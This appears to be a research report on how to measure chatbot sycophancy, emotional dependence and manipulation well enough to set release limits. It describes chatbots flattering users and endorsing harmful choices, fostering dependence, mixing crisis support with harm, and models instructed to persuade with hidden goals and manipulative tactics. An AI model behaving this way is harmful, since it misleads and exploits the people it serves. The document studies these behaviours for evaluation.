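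The rate is the number of replies that explicitly endorse the user's action, divided by the number that explicitly endorse it or explicitly don't. Cheng and colleagues explain in their earlier preprint that replies with no clear position are left out because the automated grader couldn't reliably tell neutral replies from implicitly approving ones. This left the median model with only 885 countable replies to the 3,027 advice requests.

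Leaving neutral replies out of the endorsement rate would weaken a limit based on it. Suppose 770 of 885 countable replies endorse the user, a rate of 87%. An update then turns 300 of those endorsements into replies that help with the user's plan without commenting on it. The rate falls to 470 out of 585, or 80%, though the chatbot objects no more often than before. In the published study, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so the lower rate might not reflect a real improvement. A limit should use all replies as the denominator and report the neutral ones separately.

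The community blamed the writer in every Reddit post in the set, so a model that always blamed the writer would get a perfect score. A fair test would need an equal number of posts in which the community sided with the writer.

### Evidence that affirmation does harm

Limiting endorsement is worthwhile only if endorsement affects people. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot, with the effects described earlier. In the other two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. Those who read an affirming reply rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologized or admitted fault, compared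 with 75% of the rest.

Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person or an AI made a significant difference to these judgments, even though participants rated the supposed AI as less trustworthy. The effect seems to have come from the verdict, which suggests that measures of harmful sycophancy should be based on the verdict and not on warmth.

The experiments don't help much with choosing *z*. They compared replies that affirmed the user with replies that disapproved, had no neutral group, and measured people's views shortly afterward. They give good reason to think the behavior matters, but they can't show how much harm one more percentage point would do.

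### Separating warmth from flattery

ELEPHANT, a benchmark by several of the same researchers, examines how a reply affirms the user. It uses similar advice requests and Reddit posts, plus 3,777 statements containing an unsupported assumption. Automated graders check each reply for validation (acknowledging the user's feelings), indirectness (hedging or suggesting instead of giving clear guidance) and framing (accepting the user's assumptions). Each score is the share of replies the grader flags.

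Good replies can have all of these features. Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write 50 pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion the facts supported, and the other took the user's side. ELEPHANT's validation grader flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. The framing grader did better, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when the team varied the style of the sound replies, the framing grader flagged between 70% and 96% of them.

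The model then wrote 200 replies under instructions to show no sympathy, avoid hedging, and challenge the user's assumptions wherever possible. ELEPHANT's validation score fell to 2.5% and its indirectness score to zero, close to the best possible result. The FIGS grader, however, failed 56.5% of these replies on calibrated validation. One user had written about the sudden death of a fiancée's father and the discovery of an affectionate email chain. The reply consisted of orders about the man's private correspondence and didn't acknowledge the loss. A company could therefore meet a limit on ELEPHANT's validation score by making its chatbot cold.

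A stricter definition would help direct graders to the right question. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a reply sycophantic only if the user expressed a belief or wish, the reply moved toward it, and the move made the reply less honest, less complete or less willing to correct the user. Comforting someone who is upset or changing an answer in light of new evidence doesn't meet the last condition. Graders would still have to judge whether a reply had become less honest, and the team has tried the rule on only 48 items.

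ELEPHANT also includes a test that may suit a limit better. It presents the model with a moral conflict from each person's side. A model that tells both people they were right is siding with whoever is speaking. The tester doesn't need to know who was to blame, which avoids much of the difficulty of finding a reference standard. Both people may occasionally be blameless, but that should affect the old and new versions of a chatbot equally. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't audit this test.

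### Asking the same thing in different ways

People who want reassurance often ask for it, but many benchmarks describe the situation neutrally. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models on eight wordings of each ELEPHANT prompt. The facts stayed the same, but the user might sound confident or distressed, mention that others agreed, or ask for reassurance. In a check on a subset of the prompts, asking for reassurance raised the sycophancy rate by 22.4 points on the statements with unsupported assumptions and by 15.3 points on the Reddit posts. Paraphrases of the request had nearly the same effect. Signs of distress raised the rate by 5.2 points on the Reddit posts but had almost no effect on the statements.

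Huang and colleagues also score how unstable a model's judgment is, by comparing the replies to every pair of wordings. If *m* of the eight replies to an item are sycophantic, the item's score is

$$\frac{m(8-m)}{28}.$$

The score is 0 if all eight replies agree, 0.25 if one differs from the rest, and 0.57 if they split evenly. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234 on the statements, roughly what it would score if one of the eight wordings changed its verdict on every statement. A model that flatters the user every time also scores 0, so this number can't serve as a limit by itself. Reporting the sycophancy rate separately for each wording would be more useful for a limit, because a test that used only neutral prompts could pass an update that flatters people who ask for reassurance.

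### Asking people to rate the chatbot

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, relied on human readers. In three studies with 877 participants in total, each person read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The researchers looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together and narrowed an initial list of 30 down to eight, which form three facets:

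| Facet | What the statements describe |
|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint, not disagreeing with it, and not questioning the user's assumptions |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, and trying to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and excitement about engaging with the user |

The result is an average rating, so it can't be reported as a number of failures out of a total. Both human and language-model raters scored chatbots instructed to flatter higher on every facet than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. Most updates would produce a much smaller contrast.

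Uncritical Agreement doesn't depend on whether the user was wrong, so a chatbot that supported a sensible view would also score high. Excitement correlated with favorable opinions of the chatbot, and Obsequiousness with unfavorable ones. A limit on the total score would therefore restrict both something people dislike and something they enjoy that may be harmless. The scale seems more useful for checking whether an automated grader detects the flattery that people notice than for setting a limit.

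### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy measurements from both an offline test and live use. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. On this test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the standard version of GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

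The offline score fell by 64%, close to the 69% drop in live use, which suggests that the offline test reflected real behavior. But OpenAI gave no absolute rate for live use, so the rate could have dropped from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, and doesn't say whether the same grader produced the published results. If it did, some of the improvement might come from GPT-5 learning to score well with that grader. The scores also don't measure whether GPT-5 became worse at accepting valid corrections.

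Anthropic audits its Claude models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behavior while another scores the conversation. If the same two models test an old and a new version of Claude, the scores can show which behaves better. Measuring how often Claude is sycophantic in ordinary use takes a separate study of real conversations, because Petri's conversations are designed to provoke failures.

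### Why one rate is not enough

Suppose a company tests two candidate updates, A and B, with 200 unjustified pushbacks and 200 justified ones:

| | Gives in to unjustified pushback | Capitulation rate | Accepts justified pushback | Warranted-update rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 200 | 15% | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Model B | 4 of 200 | 2% | 90 of 200 | 45% |

B would pass a 5% limit on the capitulation rate, and A would fail. But B ignores 110 of the 200 valid corrections, so a user who pointed out a real error in a tax calculation would probably get the same wrong figure again.

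Adding the two kinds of error together wouldn't solve the problem, because the total depends on how often users are right. If a share *p* of pushbacks is justified, the models' overall error rates are

$$E_A = 0.15(1-p) + 0.10p, \qquad E_B = 0.02(1-p) + 0.55p.$$

These are equal when *p* is about 0.22. A makes fewer errors if users are right more often than that, and B if they are right less often. A company could therefore make either model look better by choosing which questions to test. Separate limits, such as a maximum capitulation rate and a minimum warranted-update rate, avoid this.

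Testing whether a model accepts a justified correction is harder, because the tester needs a case where the model was wrong, and a better model is wrong less often. Each version will also get different questions right at first, so their capitulation rates will be based on different questions. In the instruction experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the effect on one model was 14.3 points across the 42 questions it had answered correctly, but 19.0 points on the 36 that the other model had also answered correctly. Testers can compare versions on the questions both answered correctly, or start both from the same prepared conversation with a mistake already in it.

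The corrections also have to be difficult enough to accept. In the main FIGS evaluation by Pulipaka and colleagues, no model refused to revise its answer when the user supplied good evidence, in any of 16 runs. That is reassuring about current models, but a test that every model passes can't detect an update that makes a chatbot slightly more stubborn. To do so, it would need some valid corrections that are awkwardly worded or take a few steps to verify.

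Even a good pair of rates would not measure coldness. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to prioritize accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures on calibrated validation rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A more balanced instruction reduced sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder than it was originally. They had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so the result may not carry over to other tests. It still suggests that a company can reduce sycophancy considerably without giving up warmth, provided it measures both.

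### Which measures could carry a limit now

| Measure | Fit to carry a limit? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulation on questions with known answers | Yes | A warranted-update rate beside it, several scripts and a checked grader |
| Opinion mirroring | For some questions | Questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's views |
| Counts of flips over many turns | No | A way to exclude justified changes of mind |
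| FIGS-style conversations | Against an earlier version only | Unpublished scenarios, an unchanged simulated user and grader, and the score for calibrated validation |
| Endorsement of the user's conduct | Against an earlier version only | All replies in the denominator, and cases where the user was right |
| ELEPHANT's validation, indirectness and framing scores | No | A judgment of whether each feature was warranted |
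| Social Sycophancy Scale | No | Better suited to checking graders |

Capitulation on factual questions is the strongest candidate for a fixed limit because the reference standard is firm and the measure's known faults can be fixed. A company could set such a limit today. For social sycophancy, nobody has established an acceptable rate, and the score depends heavily on the panel, the wording and the grader. A company can still keep all three constant and require that an update score no worse than the previous version.

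A chatbot update would need to meet both limits, one for factual questions and one for personal conversations. After the April 2025 update, the chatbot praised a user for stopping medication, and a test of factual questions might not have caught that. The weak correlations between the tests in Syco-bench are a reason not to treat a good score on facts as evidence of good behavior in personal conversations.

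## Measuring engagement, dependence and wellbeing

Sycophancy tests measure what a chatbot says, so they can miss dependence. Users can become dependent even if every reply looks acceptable, often over weeks or months. A company can look for dependence in the chatbot's replies, how people use the chatbot, what users report about themselves, and how their lives go. Each kind of evidence in the table is closer to the harm than the one above it, but takes longer to collect.

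| Evidence | Example | Can a company have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Share of replies that don't encourage emotional dependence | Yes, within days |
| Use | Minutes per week, or the share of users who return each day | Only by giving the update to some users first |
| Self-reports | Agreement with "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | Only from recruited testers or a partial release, after some weeks |
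| Users' lives | Loneliness, or time spent with other people | Early effects only, since some may take a year to appear |

Researchers usually also have to ask users about their lives, such as how lonely they feel or whom they saw that week. These questions are not about the users' relationship with a chatbot.

### OpenAI's test for emotional reliance

OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, rather than affection or frequent use alone.

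The benchmark contains more than 1,000 challenging conversations. The model writes a reply to each, and an automated grader decides whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance. If a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, for example, OpenAI wants the model to accept the compliment but say that it can't replace those people. The score is the share of replies that don't break the policy. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 15 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October 3 version scored 0.976.

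The failure rate therefore fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of 95%. Neither rate measures how often ChatGPT encourages dependence in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Choosing such cases can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose an old and a new version are equally good, each failing independently on 10% of a large pool of prompts. On a benchmark of only the prompts that the old version failed, it would score 0% and the new one about 90%.

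OpenAI can't have selected its cases that strictly, since the August version passed half of them. But its other measurements showed smaller gains. It estimated that replies falling short of its emotional reliance guidelines became about 80% less common in live traffic. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. The clinicians used a different baseline, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much the size of an improvement depends on the test. A limit should use cases that the company chose without looking at how either version handled them.

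Because the user in a fixed conversation can't react to the new version, OpenAI later added a test with a simulated user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports emotional reliance scores of 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.976 from October 2025, because the older test checks only the final reply in each conversation, while the simulated one checks all the chatbot's replies and reports the share that comply.

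Even with a high share of compliant replies, many conversations could contain a violation. If each reply complies with probability *s*, independently of the others, the share of conversations of *n* replies with at least one violation is

$$1 - s^n.$$

If violations occur independently, 15% of 20-reply conversations contain at least one when *s* = 0.992, and 63% do when *s* = 0.952. Violations probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower both figures. If every reply in an affected conversation were a violation, a score of 0.992 would mean that only 0.8% of conversations were affected. A limit should therefore cover both the share of replies that are violations and the share of conversations that contain one.

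The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so these scores aren't rates in ordinary traffic either. A model's score can also change after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.3 Instant at 0.987, half a percentage point below its launch score, in the same table as a newer model at 0.961 and that model's predecessor at 0.989. OpenAI says that these comparisons use the latest version of each older model and that the tests vary. A company should run the old and new versions side by side instead of comparing a new score with a published one.

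Tests should also cover the whole product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared chatbots in their ordinary chat interface with the same chatbots reached through an API, the direct connection that programmers and most automated tests use. The chatbots behaved so differently in the two settings that API tests alone couldn't show how a chatbot affects people in real use.

### Simulating companionship and crisis

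A policy test detects replies that a chatbot should never give, but it doesn't measure how good a companion the chatbot is. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai et al., 2026) uses a user simulator trained on real people's messages to hold 20-turn conversations with 28 chatbots, in Chinese and English. Each simulated user has layers of personal information and reveals more only if the chatbot responds well. For example, one user who is terrified of her upcoming marriage opens up if the chatbot recognizes that she fears losing control of her life, but withdraws if it affectionately tells her that her fear is normal and that she will be happy.

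Three language models then judge the chatbot on ten capabilities, including emotional validation, keeping appropriate boundaries and "calibrated challenge" (disagreeing helpfully). The most common failure was sounding warm without giving real support. Chatbots built for role-play ranked near the bottom.

CompanionBench treats deep disclosure as a success if the chatbot has earned it, which makes it a doubtful basis for a limit on dependence. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Among those who used it for companionship, people who disclosed more reported lower wellbeing. This doesn't show that disclosure harmed them, but a chatbot could score well on CompanionBench while making lonely people more dependent. CompanionBench's ratings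 for boundaries and calibrated challenge would be more useful for a limit than its disclosure measure.

*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, ran more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviors in dozens of models. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. However, they increasingly combined helpful and harmful behavior in one reply, such as recommending support while helping to write a farewell note.

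A grader that only looked for a recommendation to seek help would pass that reply, so a limit needs to count the harmful part separately. Transluce's simulations cover crises, not growing attachment, but it plans to publish its tools by the end of 2026, and other testers could then adapt them. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a similar framework called SIM-VAIL. Its developers tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations and found that risk usually built up over several turns.

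Some changes in a chatbot's behavior take longer to appear than any simulated conversation lasts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 386 conversations from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions. As the weeks passed, it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within rather than from outside events, it also became more likely to set boundaries or refer people elsewhere, and less likely to challenge what they said. The accumulated history may have changed the chatbot's behavior, or the users may have begun writing differently. A company could test the first possibility before release by loading several weeks of invented history into the chatbot's memory.

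### Why heavy use is not the same as harm

Once real people have an update, the company can measure use almost immediately. The usual measures are session length, the number of messages, and return rates, such as the share of users who come back the next day. They can move in different directions. Total time is

$$\text{minutes per week} = \text{active days} \times \text{sessions per active day} \times \text{minutes per session}.$$

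Someone who has one 15-minute session a day, four days a week, spends an hour a week with the chatbot. If an update leads them to have three five-minute sessions a day, six days a week, their weekly total rises to 90 minutes, though each session is a third as long. Under a limit on session length alone, this change would count as an improvement.

Feeling dependent also seems more closely related to how often people use chatbots than to how long each session lasts. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the rest several times a week. Session length did not differ significantly between the groups.

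Heavy use can simply mean that a chatbot is useful. In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing, while those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing. People with smaller social networks were more likely to want companionship. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the circumstances that led people to use it.

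Signs of overreliance aren't proof of harm either. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app. It looked for compulsive or exclusive reliance and for signs that users were giving up their own judgment. At least one of these behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but observable harm appeared in only 10.5%. The true rate of harm may be higher, since users may not mention it in the conversation. Even so, a company that counted every sign of reliance as harm would greatly overstate the problem.

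### A limit on time spent

A limit that prohibited any increase in use would block many good updates. A more sensible one would allow an increase only if users got something in return. Suppose an A/B test gives these invented results after four weeks:

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per user per week | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Tasks completed per user per week | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
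| Users who, a week later, call the time well spent | 70% | 70% | 71% |

Both updates raise the time spent by 10%. Update A should fail, because users complete no more tasks and are no more satisfied. Update B could pass, because they complete 17% more tasks. Write $\Delta T$, $\Delta C$ and $\Delta S$ for the changes in time, completed tasks and later satisfaction. The rule is then that an update passes if

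$$\Delta T \le m \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta C \ge c \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta S \ge s,$$

where the company sets *m*, *c* and *s* before the test.

The company also has to decide what counts as a completed task. For programming, it could check whether the code ran. For other requests, it could check whether the user soon asked for the same thing again, or ask the user whether the task was done. A conversation about loneliness has no task to complete, so only the user's satisfaction could justify more time spent on it.

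Satisfaction is the weakest part of the rule. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies higher, so ratings collected right after a conversation could be higher because of flattery. Asking users a week later whether the advice worked would be better, but they might still be pleased if the chatbot had persuaded them that they were right in a quarrel. When satisfaction is the justification for increased use, the update should also have to pass the limits on sycophancy. Allowing either tasks or satisfaction to justify the increase also gives a bad update two chances to pass by luck.

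The averages must include everyone the company assigned to each version, even those who stopped using it. Meta's "engagement depth" counts only active users, so it can rise when light users leave, even if nobody uses the chatbot more. Averages can also fail to show a small group of very heavy users, so the company could separately limit the share of users who spend more than, say, two hours a day on the chatbot.

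Random assignment can show whether an update changed how much people use the chatbot, but not whether any extra use was harmful. The test also has to run long enough for the novelty to wear off, so a limit on time spent using the chatbot would probably delay a release by several weeks.

### Counting users who seem attached

Companies can also look for signs of attachment in what users write. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI called this an initial estimate that could change materially as its methods and users changed.

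When a condition is this rare, small detection errors can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose 1,500 in a million users are attached, and a detector finds 80% of them while clearing 99.9% of everyone else. It flags 1,200 attached users and about 1,000 others, for a reported rate of 0.22%. If it clears only 99.8% of the others, the number of false alarms doubles and the reported rate rises to 0.32%, even though the number of attached users is the same. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases.

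The overall rate also depends on who uses ChatGPT, so it could rise after an update just because more lonely people had signed up. Comparing the two groups in an A/B test avoids this, and using the same detector for both largely cancels out its errors. But the errors won't cancel if the update changes how people write. A warmer chatbot might lead users to write more affectionately without making them more dependent, and the detector could mistake the affection for dependence.

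### Asking users whether they are dependent

Questionnaires can measure feelings that users never express to the chatbot. Researchers have adapted several dependence scales from research on addiction and unhealthy relationships. Respondents rate their agreement with items such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" or "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots".

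Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults casts doubt on these scales. Even the 74 respondents who considered themselves dependent scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale, as did the other respondents. Both groups' median answer to the item on emotional dependence was 1 out of 5, the strongest disagreement possible. Those who considered themselves dependent did stand out on some items, such as becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot.

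Their accounts suggest why. They described turning to a chatbot by habit and letting it do their schoolwork or make their decisions, and some felt their skills were fading. Only five of the 74 mentioned reasons related to companionship. Someone can depend on a chatbot much as they depend on a calculator, without missing it emotionally. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match what these users experience. Some respondents may also have used "dependent" loosely, and without a reference standard nobody can tell how many.

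Psychologists have not yet established such a standard. A review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The studies did not show that these bonds amount to true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. A company therefore has no sound basis for a limit such as "no more than 1% of users may be dependent".

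It could still give the same questions to users of the old and new versions and limit how much their answers differ. Because most people choose the lowest answer, the share who agree with an item is more informative than the average. If 2% of users moved from 1 to 5 on a five-point item, the average would rise by just 0.08. The questions should also cover practical reliance, such as whether people still make decisions or start projects without the chatbot. Any change would take a few weeks to appear in the answers.

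One result from the survey connects dependence with sycophancy. Milton and colleagues asked about 15 design features that might affect how much people used chatbots, and only validation of users' thoughts and feelings clearly separated those who considered themselves dependent from the rest. Those who considered themselves dependent said it somewhat increased their use, while the rest said it made little difference. These answers are self-reports rather than measurements of how validation affected use.

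### What randomized trials can show

Researchers need controlled experiments to find out whether a chatbot changes people's lives. In 2025, Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They compared loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use across the groups.

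The assigned conditions had modest and mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Voice at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Most clearly, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use. This doesn't show that the extra time caused the harm, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot and lonelier people may have talked to it more.

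In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a control group, one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly compared with the control group, and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to AI. Those who took the longer break also saw more people in person and spent more time socializing. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

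This trial is better evidence that chatbot use affects people's social lives, and it suggests that a company can't check only users who seek companionship. But participants knew whether they had given up AI, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. The trial also compared using AI with not using it, while setting a limit on an update requires comparing two versions of one chatbot.

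The difference between two versions is likely to be much smaller. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. A large chatbot company can easily find that many users, but getting a representative group of them to keep answering questions for a month would be harder.

A company could run such a trial with volunteers before a general release, though this would add at least four weeks. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some people grieve when a companion's personality changes. A survey of existing users soon after an update might pick up this grief and make a safer chatbot look harmful. New users have no old version to miss, so the company should assign some of them to each version and report their results separately.

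### Following companion users for a year

Trials this short can't detect harm that takes longer to develop. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed to them. Their wellbeing measure combined items such as life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and social support.

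Leaving out the adjustments for age and other characteristics, the analysis of use and wellbeing comes down to two equations:

$$X_2 = aX_1, \qquad W_2 = rW_1 + bX_2 + cX_1.$$

Here *X* is a measure of chatbot use, *W* is wellbeing, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the first and second surveys. The product *ab* is the part of the association between early use and later wellbeing that runs through continued use. For intensity of use, it was −0.03, so someone who began one standard deviation above average in intensity would tend to end up 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing through continued use. It was −0.02 for both companionship and disclosure. The direct associations, *c*, were not statistically significant.

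These associations are small, and the study can't establish their cause. People who used the chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot use displacing human contact. But they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so people who had lost touch with friends for other reasons could have turned to a chatbot afterward.

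Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, and those who did had started out less happy and used the chatbots less intensively. The team adjusted for such differences but couldn't rule out others. It also couldn't tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during the study.

A chatbot company would know about its own changes but would still get the results of a long study too late. OpenAI's August 2026 comparison covers its newest models and four earlier versions, the oldest released that March. A year-long study of any of them would have ended long after the company had replaced it.

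Slow studies can still help a company choose which fast measure to limit. Doctors accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug works because trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. None of the studies described here tested whether a chatbot with a better emotional reliance score leaves its users less lonely or less dependent. A company could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to two versions with clearly different scores, then asking them over several months how lonely they feel and how much time they spend with other people.

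## Measuring manipulation

A sycophantic chatbot gives users what they already want, but a chatbot can also change what they want or believe. An update that rewards purchases or return visits might teach it to do this unfairly.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion relies on facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot that tells a smoker the true risk of lung cancer is using rational persuasion, even if the risk is frightening. If it claims that one more cigarette could be fatal, it is manipulating the smoker, even though quitting would be good for them.

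A sycophantic chatbot usually adopts the user's view, while a manipulative one steers the user toward its own goal or its operator's. The two overlap when a chatbot manipulates through flattery, such as by praising a hopeless business plan so that the user keeps paying for a subscription.

The definition also requires the influence to be deliberate. Testers can't observe a model's intentions, so they measure what it writes and what happens to the people who read it.

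### Tactics and effects

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Efficacy is how much it changes people's beliefs or choices compared with a control group. A model can score high on one and low on the other.

Suppose two chatbots sell an extended warranty, and 20% of a control group buy it after reading a leaflet. One chatbot invents a deadline in 40% of its replies, but most people see through it and only 21% buy. Its propensity is 40% and its effect is one percentage point. The other invents a deadline in 2% of its replies but chooses its facts skillfully, and 35% buy. Its propensity is only 2%, but its effect is 15 points.

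Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured both quantities for Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements, and marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The control group read cards that favored one side. The other two groups exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers also instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics with one of these groups, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with the other.

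Afterward, participants marked their view again. The table shows how many of those who had started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale:

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy experiments, an automated grader checked every AI reply for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and exaggerated fear. It found at least one tactic in 8.8% of replies from the AI that only had a goal, and in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate. But the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

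The tactics may still have had an effect. Only about 500 people in each AI group had started on the other side, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of nearly 10 points. In health, the instruction to manipulate made a clear difference, but the researchers didn't count tactics there because they had validated their grader only on policy conversations.

Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to adopt the AI's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to adopt it when the AI maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

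The participants' actions changed less consistently than their views. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the AI that was told to manipulate them staked bonus money on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of the control group. In public policy, neither AI significantly increased donations to a campaign. The charities and investments were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end. Researchers can't ethically run experiments that do people real harm, so trials like these can only measure milder effects.

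A more basic problem with efficacy as a safety measure is that it also includes changes of mind that result from good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues in which political persuasion by AI worked mainly by supplying facts. A limit on efficacy alone could therefore block an update that made a chatbot better at explaining things, including talking people out of false beliefs.

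### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind already uses efficacy in decisions about its models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, as part of its rules for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels the threshold "exploratory". A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. An earlier "alert threshold" is meant to warn the company that a model may soon reach it.

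The company reports efficacy as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 316 people who talked to the AI told to manipulate moved much further toward the investment they already preferred, and 328 didn't. In the control group, 99 did and 489 didn't. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{316/328}{99/489} \approx 4.76.$$

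In percentages, that is 49% against 17%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for both that model and Gemini 3 Pro, and concludes that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach the alert threshold. The 4.76 figure also comes from Gemini 3 Pro, so the maximum probably depends on which experiments Google DeepMind includes.

The measured effect also depends on the control group. The health cards, presented as reviews from other users, were more convincing than the cards in the other two subjects, so the AI looked weaker by comparison in health. To judge an update, a company should therefore compare the new version with the old one, using the same instructions and similar participants.

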